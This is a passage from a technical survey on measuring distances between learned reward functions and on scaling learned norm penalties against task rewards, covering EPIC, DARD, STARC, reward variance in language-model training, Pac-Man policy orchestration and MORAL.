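For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with good behaviour in both mazes. The Mirage reward also had a small distance but produced a useless agent. Its distance was small because random movement rarely reaches the spot with the wrong reward. When Gleave and colleagues mixed random movement with an expert's trajectories, the distance rose to 0.40. A faulty norm penalty can also have a misleadingly small distance if the coverage distribution contains few violations.

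### Leaving out impossible transitions

Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it evaluates rewards on transitions that can't happen. A learned reward has no training data for a household robot that teleports across the room, so its value there is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, to avoid this. It replaces the random states with states that a model of the environment predicts:

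$$C_{\text{DARD}}(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The last term still pairs some states that may not follow each other, but they are close together. The second step computes the same Pearson distance as before.

In one of two experiments by Wulfe and colleagues, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Agents trained on a reward learned from labels did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward. Yet the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, almost the value for an unrelated reward, while its DARD distance was 0.03. When the reward model was also trained on impossible transitions, its EPIC distance fell to 0.01, which suggests that those transitions caused the high EPIC distance.

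The other experiment used a simulated robot arm. Under EPIC, a reward learned from preferences was slightly closer to the true reward than one learned from labels (0.165 against 0.182), although agents trained on them earned 33 and 82 points respectively. DARD's distances, 0.064 and 0.050, ranked the two rewards correctly, but the gap between them is a poor guide to how much worse the agent trained on the preference-based reward performed.

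DARD assumes the environment will behave in deployment as it did when the model was fitted. It also does badly when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison.

### What a sound and complete metric requires

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, started from the guarantees a metric should give. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under reward R₁, and J₂(π) for its return under R₂. A metric d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

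$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

If the distance is small, switching from π₁ to π₂ because π₂ does better under R₂ loses little under R₁. The loss is measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies under R₁, so it doesn't depend on the units of R₁. The metric is *complete* if, for any two reward functions, this loss is at least a fixed multiple of the distance for some pair of policies. A small distance is therefore sufficient for low regret when the metric is sound, and necessary when it is complete.

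STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of metrics with both properties. Each member works in three steps:

1. Canonicalize the reward so that neither shaping nor S′-redistribution affects it.
2. Normalize the result by dividing it by its size, according to some norm.
3. Measure the distance between the two normalized rewards.

One way to carry out the first step is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

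$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

Taking the expectation over the next states that can follow the action removes S′-redistribution. V^π(s) is the expected return from s under any fixed policy π, such as random movement. Using it as a potential cancels any shaping in the reward.

EPIC removes shaping but not S′-redistribution, and Skalse and colleagues use this gap to prove that EPIC is not sound. Suppose a lamp turns red or green with equal probability after each of the delivery robot's moves, whatever the robot does. One reward gives 100 points for green, −100 for red and −1 for ending a move in a garden. A second reward gives the same lamp points but +1 for the garden. The lamp points average zero for every action, so only the garden term affects how policies rank, and the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. However, the lamp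 accounts for nearly all the variation in both rewards, so they are almost perfectly correlated. If the sampled states include both colours equally often in every place, the EPIC distance is at most 0.005.

The regret bound of Gleave and colleagues still holds here, but it is useless. It grows with the overall size of the reward, which the lamp raises to about 100 even though only a point per garden visit is at stake. Skalse and colleagues extend the proof to every "EPIC-like" metric, one that removes only shaping, then normalizes the rewards and measures the distance between them. The proof works in any environment. If moves have deterministic outcomes, the distracting rewards can be assigned to transitions that never happen.

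EPIC is not complete either, because it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that always rank policies identically. For example, two rewards might be nonzero only for one action in one state, with values that depend on the next state. If all those values are positive, both rewards favour taking that action more often, whatever the dynamics, so their rankings are always the same. Skalse and colleagues show that DARD can fail in the same way, because rewards on impossible transitions still affect its last term. They also point out that Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound.

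To see how much this matters in practice, they generated random environments with 32 states and four actions, and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. They tested 223 metrics that combined different versions of the three steps, and measured how well each metric's distances correlated with the regret between optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for a STARC metric with the same norms. Changing the norms raised the STARC figure to 0.873. With EPIC's canonicalization, one choice of norms lowered the correlation to 0.052. Random environments are a fair test of average performance, but they don't resemble the physical settings for which Wulfe and colleagues built DARD.

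STARC metrics are harder to estimate in large environments. In a robot-arm simulation, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance is 0, but sampling error raised the estimate to 0.90, out of a maximum of 2. Rewards that differed more had larger estimates, so the ranking was still usable.

Completeness requires a reward distance metric to ignore scale. A reward and ten times that reward rank all policies the same way, so a complete metric must put them at distance zero.

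### Comparison methods since 2025

Recent work has mostly dealt with data and computing requirements, and it still compares rewards without regard to scale. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) considers datasets that contain only a few of the possible transitions. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start, action and end, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's averages become unreliable when so many transitions are missing. In a simulation with eight states, the canonical value of a purely shaped reward should have been constant, but its standard deviation rose from 0 with every transition present to 2.84 with a third missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

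Nyanhongo and colleagues object to STARC because estimating V^π takes much of the computation that direct comparison was supposed to save. Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adds correction terms that use states reachable in the data. Its last step is again to compute the Pearson distance.

Tran and colleagues also score the rewards they recover by plain correlation with the true ones. With 128 agents in a driving simulation, the correlation was 0.88 in states that only other agents had visited. Multiplying every recovered reward by ten would not change this correlation.

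A lower EPIC distance from the true reward may not indicate a better reward model, although the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as a sign of one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied programs that repeatedly rewrite a reward to improve the agent trained on it. The agents improved, but their rewards got no closer to the benchmark's own reward. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 across one set of robot tasks and +0.08 across another, but it reached 0.4 in either direction on single tasks.

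This result is compatible with the PointMaze experiment. A large distance doesn't imply bad behaviour, even though the regret bound implies that a small one leads to good behaviour, because policies trained on very different rewards can learn the same skill. The distances were also computed on transitions from a competent policy, which reveal little about a reward's effect elsewhere.

### Measuring the combined reward

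When applied to a norm penalty alone, all these metrics assign zero distance between R_norm and 10·R_norm, although the delivery robot trespassed with the first and not with the second. Adding the task reward to each penalty and measuring the distance between the two sums fixes this. This case does not appear in the papers on these metrics, so the calculation below is an illustration with no published source.

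Suppose that, after canonicalization, the task reward and the norm penalty are uncorrelated over the coverage distribution and each has a variance of 1. Canonicalization is linear, so the canonical form of a sum is the sum of the canonical forms. The correlation between the two combined rewards is then

$$\rho(R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{norm}},\; R_{\text{task}} + 10R_{\text{norm}}) = \frac{1 + 10}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{11}{\sqrt{202}} \approx 0.77$$

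and the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.774}{2}} \approx 0.34$$

This is nearly half the distance to an unrelated reward. For any two trade-off weights w and v, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{1 + wv}{\sqrt{(1+w^2)(1+v^2)}}$$

so the effect of a tenfold error depends on where it happens:

| Correct weight | Weight used | Distance between penalties | Distance between sums |
|---|---|---|---|
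| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.04 |

An error in the penalty's weight changes the sum most when the penalty and the task reward have comparable influence. If the penalty is negligible at both the correct and the mistaken weight, or dominates at both, the sum hardly changes.

These figures depend heavily on the coverage distribution. Suppose the penalty is −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and only one sampled transition in 10,000 is a violation. Its standard deviation is about 0.01 instead of 1. Raising its weight from 1 to 10 therefore has the same effect on the distance as raising the weight of a unit-variance penalty from 0.01 to 0.1, and the distance between the sums is only 0.04. But if the break-even weight lies between 1 and 10, that change could still decide whether the agent ever violates the norm. A designer should therefore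 include trajectories from agents that break the norm often, as Gleave and colleagues did with their mixture in the maze.

The comparison also needs a correct sum of norm penalties and task rewards. Researchers can define one in a benchmark. Elsewhere, someone first has to supply the exchange rate between the two, for instance by estimating it from choices at varied stakes, because no metric can provide it. Without that rate, a designer can still measure the distance between the sums at two plausible weights as a rough check on whether the choice of weight matters.

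### Accuracy and spread in language models

Chatbot developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy discards even more information than EPIC does. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it, and neither does changing the gaps between scores, as long as their order stays the same.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a reward model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well training will go. Training also depends on *reward variance*, which is how much the scores differ among the answers a language model is likely to give. Training pushes the language model toward answers that score above its average, so the push is weak when its likely answers all score about the same. They prove that, as the variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the expected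 reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow to train on if its reward variance is low enough.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models. A stronger reward model stood in for human judgment and defined the "true" reward. Five of the six learned from different mixtures of answer pairs. The sixth ranked every pair correctly, but the researchers had squeezed its scores together, so their variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. Training with this model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models did.

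After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the model's own answers correlated at −0.28, and the average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed model, which Razin and colleagues included as an illustration, and they warn that accuracy need not correlate negatively in general. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because with an inaccurate reward model the true reward levels off sooner and may start to fall.

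Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, because multiplying a reward by c multiplies its variance by c². Their experiment therefore compares how widely each model separates the likely answers, and doesn't test the effect of scale itself.

With two rewards, both scale and separation affect the outcome. If the task reward and the norm penalty are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is

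$$\mathrm{Var}(R_{\text{task}}) + w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(R_{\text{norm}})$$

If a task reward has a variance of 0.63 and a norm penalty has a variance of 0.11, the highest and lowest values in the experiment, the penalty supplies about 15% of the total variance at a penalty weight of w = 1 and about 95% at w = 10. The norm model is equally accurate in both cases.

Variance also depends on the language model being trained. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several language models, and the best reward model depended on the language model. A harm penalty hardly varies for a model that almost never gives harmful answers, but it varies a lot for one that gives them half the time. The same trade-off weight can therefore give the norm a large influence on one model's training and very little on another's.

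## Pac-Man and the ghosts: matching the size of the weights

One way to add a learned penalty to a task reward is to rescale the penalty until the two sets of numbers are equally large. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues did this in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018) for a Pac-Man agent that learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. But "equally large" has several reasonable definitions. With their learned weights and the same trade-off setting, leaving a ghost alone scores higher under one definition, while eating it scores higher under another.

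### Learning the norm from play

Pac-Man earns 10 points for each dot it eats and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per step. If it touches a ghost, it loses 500 points and the game ends. For 40 frames after Pac-Man eats one of two special capsules, the ghosts move at half speed and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. An eaten ghost returns to the centre of the maze and becomes dangerous again. The score can't exceed 2,170 points, 800 of which come from eating four ghosts, so the limit without eating ghosts is 1,370.

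Noothigattu and colleagues chose "do not eat ghosts" as the norm and hid it from the learning agent. To produce demonstrations, they trained a player on the game reward plus a 1,000-point penalty for each ghost eaten, then replaced 3% of its moves with random ones to imitate human error. They would have preferred human players, and they point out that building such a demonstrator requires already knowing the norm.

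They ran inverse reinforcement learning on 100 demonstrations, using the method from Abbeel and Ng (2004), *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Abbeel and Ng developed it for tasks such as driving, where people perform well but can't write down how they weigh speed against safety. The method treats the reward as a weighted sum of features and chooses the weights by a wide-margin heuristic similar to Ng and Russell's. The features were the four events in the table, which the game also scores, so the learner could represent the norm through weights on existing features.

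| Event | Game reward | Learned from ordinary play | Learned from ghost-avoiding play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 0.00244 | 0.00284 |
| Winning | 500 | 0.13880 | 0.05507 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 0.28249 | −0.97059 |
| Losing | −500 | −0.94917 | −0.23434 |

The third column comes from a check in which the researchers ran the same algorithm on games played by an agent trained only for points. The last column is the learned reward they used, and they took its ghost weight as clear evidence that eating ghosts strongly violates the norm. The weight's sign is certainly right, but its size depends on the cap that such a heuristic needs. Abbeel and Ng limit the Euclidean length of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) to 1, and both learned columns have a length of 1.00.

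Noothigattu and colleagues therefore multiplied the learned weights by a constant to make their *L1 norm*, the sum of their absolute values, similar to that of the game weights. That norm is 1,210 for the game weights and about 1.263 for the learned ones, so matching them exactly requires multiplying each learned weight by about 958. Eating a ghost then scores −930, losing −225, winning 53 and eating a dot 2.7.

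### Choosing between two policies

Two policies were then trained, one on the game reward and one on the rescaled learned reward. Over 100 games, the score-seeking policy averaged 1,676 points, with a best game of 2,144. The ghost-avoiding policy averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game.

The 0.03 figure does not by itself show that the algorithm learned the norm, because ordinary caution can also keep the count low. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues used the same maze to test an agent that had no norm and could not tell edible ghosts from dangerous ones. It learned to avoid both, and ate about 0.05 ghosts per game while averaging 1,189 points. The learned weights are better evidence, since they penalize eating a ghost about four times as heavily as losing the game.

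To combine the two policies, Noothigattu and colleagues used *policy orchestration*, in which a third component decides at every step which policy controls Pac-Man. Their orchestrator is a *contextual bandit*, a learner that sees a description of the situation, picks one of several options and observes the payoff only of the option it picked. Its description of the game contained just a constant and the distance to the nearest edible ghost. After each step, it received the payoff

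$$\lambda\big(r^C + \gamma V^C(s')\big) + (1-\lambda)\big(r^R + \gamma V^R(s')\big)$$

Here r^C is the rescaled learned reward for the step and r^R is the game reward. V^C(s′) is the value of the next state if the ghost-avoiding policy takes over, and V^R(s′) is its value if the score-seeking policy does. The user chooses λ. When λ is 0, the orchestrator should always use the score-seeking policy, and when λ is 1, it should always use the ghost-avoiding one.

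The researchers also describe the simpler option of adding the two rewards and training one policy on the sum. They preferred orchestration because an observer can see which policy is in control at any moment. This is an advantage, but orchestration still needs an exchange rate, because the payoff that trains the bandit is also a weighted sum of the two rewards.

They trained an orchestrator for 100 games at each value of λ and tested it on 100 more. The orchestrator ate many ghosts up to λ = 0.215 and almost none above 0.22. The change is probably this abrupt because every ghost earns the same 200 points and incurs the same penalty, so nearly all the choices have similar break-even weights. If ghosts were worth different amounts, the orchestrator would probably give them up one kind at a time as λ rose.

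At moderate settings above the threshold, the orchestrator learned to play for points until Pac-Man ate a capsule, switch to the ghost-avoiding policy while any ghost was edible, and then switch back. *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), a shorter paper by the same team, reports the same results. Switching could add little to the score in this game because the ghost-avoiding policy alone averaged within about 100 points of the highest score possible without eating ghosts.

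### Four versions of "the same size"

Matching L1 norms is one form of normalization. A designer could equally match the Euclidean lengths, also called L2 norms, or the largest weight in each set. How much this choice matters can be worked out from the published weights, although Noothigattu and colleagues did not do this calculation. If eating a ghost earns 200 game points and incurs a penalty of g, then on immediate rewards alone the two balance when

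$$(1-\lambda)\cdot 200 = \lambda g, \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{200}{200+g}$$

| Rescaling rule | Penalty g per ghost | Break-even λ | Choice at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 0.97 | 0.995 | Eat |
| Match L1 norms | 930 | 0.177 | Abstain |
| Match L2 norms | 713 | 0.219 | Eat |
| Match largest weights | 500 | 0.286 | Eat |

At λ = 0.2, eating a ghost adds 160 points from the game. The L1 version subtracts 186, for a net loss of 26, while the L2 version subtracts 143, for a net gain of 17. The two versions use the same demonstrations, learned reward and stated trade-off, and differ only in how they define the size of the weights.

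Matching the largest weights makes eating a ghost exactly as bad as losing the game, and matching L1 norms makes it nearly twice as bad. Neither ratio comes from the demonstrator, whose reward for eating a ghost was −800 if the 1,000-point penalty came on top of the usual 200-point bonus.

Normalization also removes most of the information about how strict the norm is. If the algorithm recovered the demonstrator's reward perfectly, the weights would be 10, 500, −800 and −500, with an L1 norm of 1,810. Rescaling them to match the game's L1 norm of 1,210 would shrink the ghost penalty from 800 to 535. If the demonstrator's penalty had been 10,000 points per ghost instead of 1,000, the net ghost weight would be −9,800, about twelve times as large, but the rescaled penalty would only double, to 1,097. An L1 match can't raise the penalty above 1,210, however strict the norm is.

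The penalty also depends on parts of the game that have nothing to do with ghosts. If the designer raised the bonus for winning from 500 to 5,000 and kept the same learned weights, the L1 norm of the game reward would rise to 5,710 and the rescaled ghost penalty would rise from 930 to about 4,390, even though a ghost would still be worth 200 points. The penalty also depends on the list of features. The L1 norm counts a dot once, at 10 points, although the maze holds 97 dots, which are worth 970 points together, more than the original bonus for winning.

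The break-even figure for L2 matching, 0.219, falls within the measured range of 0.215 to 0.22, while the figure for L1 matching, which the researchers describe, falls outside it. This is not evidence that they used L2 matching, because the experiment doesn't directly test the calculation. The real bandit also counts future value, and V^R includes points from ghosts that the score-seeking policy would go on to eat, even if the orchestrator would later stop it. Eating a ghost also puts a dangerous one back in the maze. These effects could move the threshold, as could the bandit's very limited view of the game.

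### Anchoring on a shared event

A designer could pick one event that has a value in both rewards and scale the learned weights until the two values match, instead of comparing whole sets of weights. Losing is a natural choice. It is worth −500 in the game and −0.234 in the learned reward, so multiplying the learned weights by about 2,134 makes the two equal. The penalty for a ghost becomes 2,071 points, and the break-even λ on immediate rewards is about 0.088. Matching the bonus for winning instead gives a ghost penalty of 8,812 points and a break-even λ of about 0.022.

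Anchoring has a clearer rationale than matching norms. It assumes that the demonstrator and the game's designer care equally about the chosen event, and a reader can at least examine that assumption. It was true in this experiment, because the demonstrator's training reward included the usual 500 points for winning and the usual penalty for losing. Yet the two anchors give values that differ by a factor of four, and both are far from the demonstrator's −800.

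The researchers' own check shows that the error comes from the ratios between the learned weights. A ghost is worth 20 dots in the game reward but about 116 in the reward recovered from ordinary play. Noothigattu and colleagues considered the two rewards almost equivalent in their optimal policies. This is plausible, because a player who eats every dot anyway, and every ghost that is safe to catch, may play the same way at either ratio. Abbeel and Ng guarantee only that the resulting policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's reward, not that the algorithm finds that reward.

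This check is a small test of the rescaling rules because the true value of a ghost is known. A good rule should turn the recovered ghost weight of 0.28249 back into 200 points.

| Rule | Value of a ghost (true value 200) |
|---|---|
| Anchor on a dot | 1,158 |
| Anchor on winning | 1,018 |
| Anchor on losing | 149 |
| Match L1 norms | 249 |
| Match L2 norms | 208 |
| Match largest weights | 149 |

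Matching L2 norms comes closest, but a single game with four features is no reason to trust it elsewhere. The two rewards matched here were meant to be the same, so their total sizes should agree, whereas a norm penalty and a task reward measure different things, so their sizes need not.

An anchor would work if the data determined the ratios, which data can do when it includes choices at varied stakes. But the player in these demonstrations almost always made its preferred move, and its random mistakes were equally likely however bad they were, so the mistakes don't show how heavily it penalizes each event.

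### Counting the game twice

The learned reward has a further problem that rescaling can't fix. It gives positive weight to dots and winning and negative weight to losing, none of which has anything to do with the norm. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, published in August 2026, Knoks and Slavkovik object that it blends the game's rewards with the intended moral penalties. They argue that a system needs a separate moral reward before anyone can call its actions morally right or wrong, and that this one has none, so there is no principled basis for describing the agent's behaviour as moral. (They reprint the learned weight for winning as 0.5507. The original is 0.05507, and anchoring on the misprint would make the ghost penalty ten times too small.)

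Whether morality needs a reward function of its own is a philosophical question, but the blend also has a practical consequence. Let N be the pure norm penalty, −1,000 per ghost, and suppose the algorithm perfectly recovers what the demonstrator maximized, which is R_task + N. Adding this to the task reward with weight w gives

$$R_{\text{task}} + w(R_{\text{task}} + N) = (1+w)\Big(R_{\text{task}} + \frac{w}{1+w}\,N\Big)$$

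The sum includes the game's goals twice, once directly and once through the learned reward. Dividing the sum by 1 + w doesn't change the best policy, so the agent behaves as if the norm penalty were only w/(1+w) of its true size. At w = 1, the agent acts as if the penalty for a ghost were 500 points instead of 1,000. Raising w brings the fraction closer to 1, but no positive weight makes the agent stricter than the demonstrator. At w = 2, the norm has two-thirds of the weight it had in the demonstrations, whereas a designer who thought the learned reward was a pure penalty would expect its influence to double.

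Noothigattu and colleagues' version gives the game reward a weight of 1 − λ, which changes the algebra:

$$(1-\lambda)R_{\text{task}} + \lambda(R_{\text{task}} + N) = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda N$$

With perfect recovery and no rescaling, the total weight on the game's goals stays at 1, and λ is the fraction of the demonstrator's penalty that the agent keeps. At λ = 0.2, the agent's penalty for eating a ghost is 200 points, equal to the reward for eating it. Setting λ to 0.5 halves a penalty that the demonstrator had already weighed against the game, although it looks like an even balance between the game and the norm.

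In the experiment, the recovery was imperfect, so the second copy of the game's goals also distorted the first. In the game, a win is worth 500 points and a loss −500. With the L1-matched weights and λ = 0.5, a win is worth 276 points and a loss −362. The term meant to represent the norm therefore unintentionally makes Pac-Man more averse to dying.

The blend does not cause this harm when the agent optimizes it alone, because it already includes the demonstrator's own trade-off. Noothigattu and colleagues considered using only the ghost-avoiding policy but argued against it. People who demonstrate a norm well may be poor at the task, may never show what to do in dangerous or tedious situations, and may miss strategies that a trained agent would find. These are good reasons to want a separate task reward, but the learned penalty should then leave the task out.

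### Learning only what the task reward leaves out

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that does this. The method starts from a known task reward and learns only a *residual*, the penalty that must be subtracted from the task reward to explain the demonstrations. The known reward already includes dots and wins, so a correct residual contains only the penalty for ghosts. Glazier and colleagues also point out that the residual is automatically on the same scale as the task reward. They criticize the Pac-Man system because nobody can extract its constraints and move them to another environment, and because switching between two policies doesn't necessarily optimize both goals together.

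The automatic scale relies on the Boltzmann model of noisy choice, with the inverse temperature β fixed at 1. In the researchers' test grids, each straight step subtracts 4 points and entering a forbidden cell subtracts another 50, for a total of 54. If the demonstrators' true β were 0.5, the method would fit a total of 27, remove the known 4 and report a penalty of 23 instead of 50. It would also report a spurious penalty of 5 for reaching the goal, because it would fit a reward of 5 where the known reward is 10. A designer would at least notice the problem from penalties on events that no norm forbids.

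In the published tests, Glazier and colleagues compared each learned penalty with the spread of the rewards to get a probability that a constraint exists, then counted false alarms and missed constraints. Both fell as the number of demonstrations grew. This shows that the method finds the right cells, but gives little evidence that it learns the right penalty sizes, such as 50 where the true penalty is 50.

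The team's earlier paper, *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), used the same method and then mixed the resulting policy with one trained on the task alone. As the weight on the task-only policy rose, the mixture moved further from the demonstrators' behaviour. The algebra above predicts this, since the constrained policy already contained their trade-off and any further weight on the task diluted it.

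When the task reward is also unknown, it can't be subtracted. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, learn the overall reward and split it into a task part and a constraint part, looking for the split that makes the policies trained on the two parts as different as possible. In new scenarios, their method had a task-success rate up to 72% higher than the next best method. The two parts share a scale because they add up to a single learned reward. If a designer replaced the task part with a handwritten reward, the two might no longer share a scale.

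### Tuning the weight by watching the agent

The best defence of L1 matching is that it only provides a starting point, since a designer can compensate for any constant multiplying the learned reward by changing λ. With the Pac-Man weights, λ = 0.2 under L1 matching produces the same combined reward, up to an overall factor, as λ = 0.246 under L2 matching. A designer who tries many values of λ and watches the agent play will find the same set of behaviours either way. Rescaling still helps, because without it the break-even λ would be about 0.995, and a search in steps of 0.1 would find an agent that eats ghosts at every setting below 1.

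Noothigattu and colleagues ran such a search, which showed that a designer who wants no ghosts eaten should set λ above 0.22. The same approach would catch a weight that is much too low in other systems. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), for example, a Pac-Man agent that gave its norm-compliance model little importance ate around two ghosts per game, which anyone watching would notice. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also allows this kind of human judgment, since it can return several policies for the designer to test and choose from.

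But to tune λ this way, the designer has to know which violations to count. The researchers could count eaten ghosts because they had chosen the norm themselves. A designer who learns norms because there are too many to list can't count violations of the ones nobody has identified. With several learned norms, a single λ also can't correct the ratios between their penalties.

Watching the agent play also reveals little about how strict it would be at higher stakes than it has faced. Under L1 matching, and counting only immediate rewards, the exchange rate is about 400 points per ghost at λ = 0.3 and about 8,400 at λ = 0.9. Both agents refuse a ghost worth 200 points, so they look the same in this game. If a new level gave 500 points per ghost, only the λ = 0.3 agent would start eating them.

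*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point with an expert who always takes a path worth 9 points instead of a forbidden one worth 10. A penalty of 1.5 explains this behaviour but fails to deter the agent in a new environment where the permitted path is worth only 8.

Noothigattu and colleagues call λ a parameter for the user to choose, and give no advice on how much a ghost should matter. They suggest future work on whether λ can be learned from demonstrations.

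## MORAL: dividing by the expert's return, then asking people

In the Pac-Man system, the user set the trade-off by hand. MORAL (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning) infers it during training by showing a person pairs of examples of the agent's behaviour and asking which is better. MORAL also rescales each learned reward, but here the person's answers can correct a badly chosen scale.

### From demonstrations to rescaled rewards

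Peschl and colleagues start with demonstrations from several experts, who may follow different norms. For each expert they run adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. AIRL trains two models against each other: a policy π that imitates the expert, and a *discriminator* that estimates the probability that a step came from the expert and not from the imitator:

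$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The imitator receives a higher reward for steps that the discriminator attributes to the expert, so its behaviour gradually approaches the expert's. When training ends, the function f inside the discriminator is the learned reward.

MORAL then divides each learned reward by the size of the return that its own imitation policy earns:

$$\bar f_i(s,a) = \frac{f_i(s,a)}{|J(\pi_i)|}$$

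J(πᵢ) is the average discounted return of expert i's imitator under fᵢ. After the division, the imitator's return is 1, or −1 if it was negative before. A handwritten task reward can be another component alongside the learned rewards.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

The agent trains on a weighted sum of these components. At the start, MORAL treats all sets of nonnegative weights with a Euclidean length of at most 1 as equally likely. It then repeats three steps:

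1. Train the agent for a while on the average of the weights that are still plausible.
2. Show a person two trajectories from that training and ask which is better.
3. Make the weights that predicted the answer more likely, and the others less likely.

The prediction comes from the Bradley-Terry model, with each trajectory scored by the weighted sum of its rewards. The third step applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the current probability of each set of weights by the probability of the person's answer under those weights.

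To save the person's time, MORAL searches the agent's recent trajectories for an informative pair. Each comparison has two possible answers, and MORAL scores the pair by how much of the distribution over weights the less informative answer would remove. In practice, this favours pairs for which it predicts that the two answers are about equally likely. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two identical trajectories get the highest possible score, although comparing them would reveal nothing. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) instead chooses queries by expected information gain, which is zero for an identical pair.

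### Why the scale still matters

If a penalty is ten times too small, enough answers from people will raise its weight tenfold relative to the others. Peschl and colleagues normalize anyway, because the scale determines how far each answer moves the distribution over weights.

Suppose trajectory A scores 1 point higher than B for helping people and 1 point lower for cleaning. With weights of 0.8 on helping and 0.2 on cleaning, A's total is 0.6 higher than B's, and with the weights swapped it is 0.6 lower. If the person picks A, the odds of the first set of weights against the second rise by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8. With rewards ten times as large, the factor would be about 400. With rewards a hundred times as large, it would be about 10²⁶, and one careless answer would nearly eliminate every set of weights that clearly favours cleaning.

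Larger rewards act like a higher inverse temperature β, so the choice of divisor also implies an assumption about human error. Peschl and colleagues mention an extra constant that could reduce the weight of each answer, but they found it unnecessary after normalization. They also considered MO-MPO, the algorithm from *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*. It lets a designer state preferences independently of reward scale, but the designer has to know those preferences already.

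### Two test environments

In Emergency, an agent shares a six-by-six grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. It has 75 steps, and each step at the extinguisher earns 0.1 task points. The task reward does not depend on saving people, so the norm of helping them comes from 50 demonstrations by an agent trained to save as many as possible. A simulated judge always prefers the trajectory with more people saved and uses time at the extinguisher only to break ties.

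| | People saved | Steps at extinguisher | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 5.76 | 40.08 | 25 |
| Preferences only | 5.62 | 12.32 | 1,000 |

The second row is the method of Christiano and colleagues, which learns one reward from comparisons alone. The extra comparisons were meant to make up for its lack of demonstrations and task reward. The result shows that the demonstrations and task reward are useful, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of learning the weights. After 10 comparisons, MORAL consistently saved everyone but spent less time at the extinguisher.

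Emergency is also an easy test of the exchange rate, because an episode can yield at most 7.5 task points. Any rate above 7.5 points per person, whether 8 or 800, fits every answer the judge could give, so MORAL only had to find a large enough weight.

In Delivery, a harder task, the agent has 50 steps on a 16-by-16 grid to deliver packages to 12 locations, help 12 people and clean 12 dirty tiles. The grid also holds eight vases, which break if the agent steps on them. One set of demonstrations shows helping and the other shows cleaning, and both avoid the vases. The simulated judge had a target ratio of deliveries, people helped and tiles cleaned, such as 3:1:1, and chose whichever of two trajectories came closer to it. Peschl and colleagues varied the target ratio across runs and used 25 comparisons in each.

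Most of the resulting policies matched their targets closely. The judge ignored vases, but both experts had avoided them, so some policies broke none while still delivering a reasonable number of packages. Policies broke more vases as deliveries got higher priority, because the delivery reward doesn't penalize breakage. The preference-only baseline, given 5,000 comparisons, matched the targets only loosely and didn't learn to avoid vases for two of the three ratios it was tested on. Its judge preferred trajectories that resembled MORAL's average results, so the baseline had little chance of beating MORAL.

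### Random, careless and hostile answers

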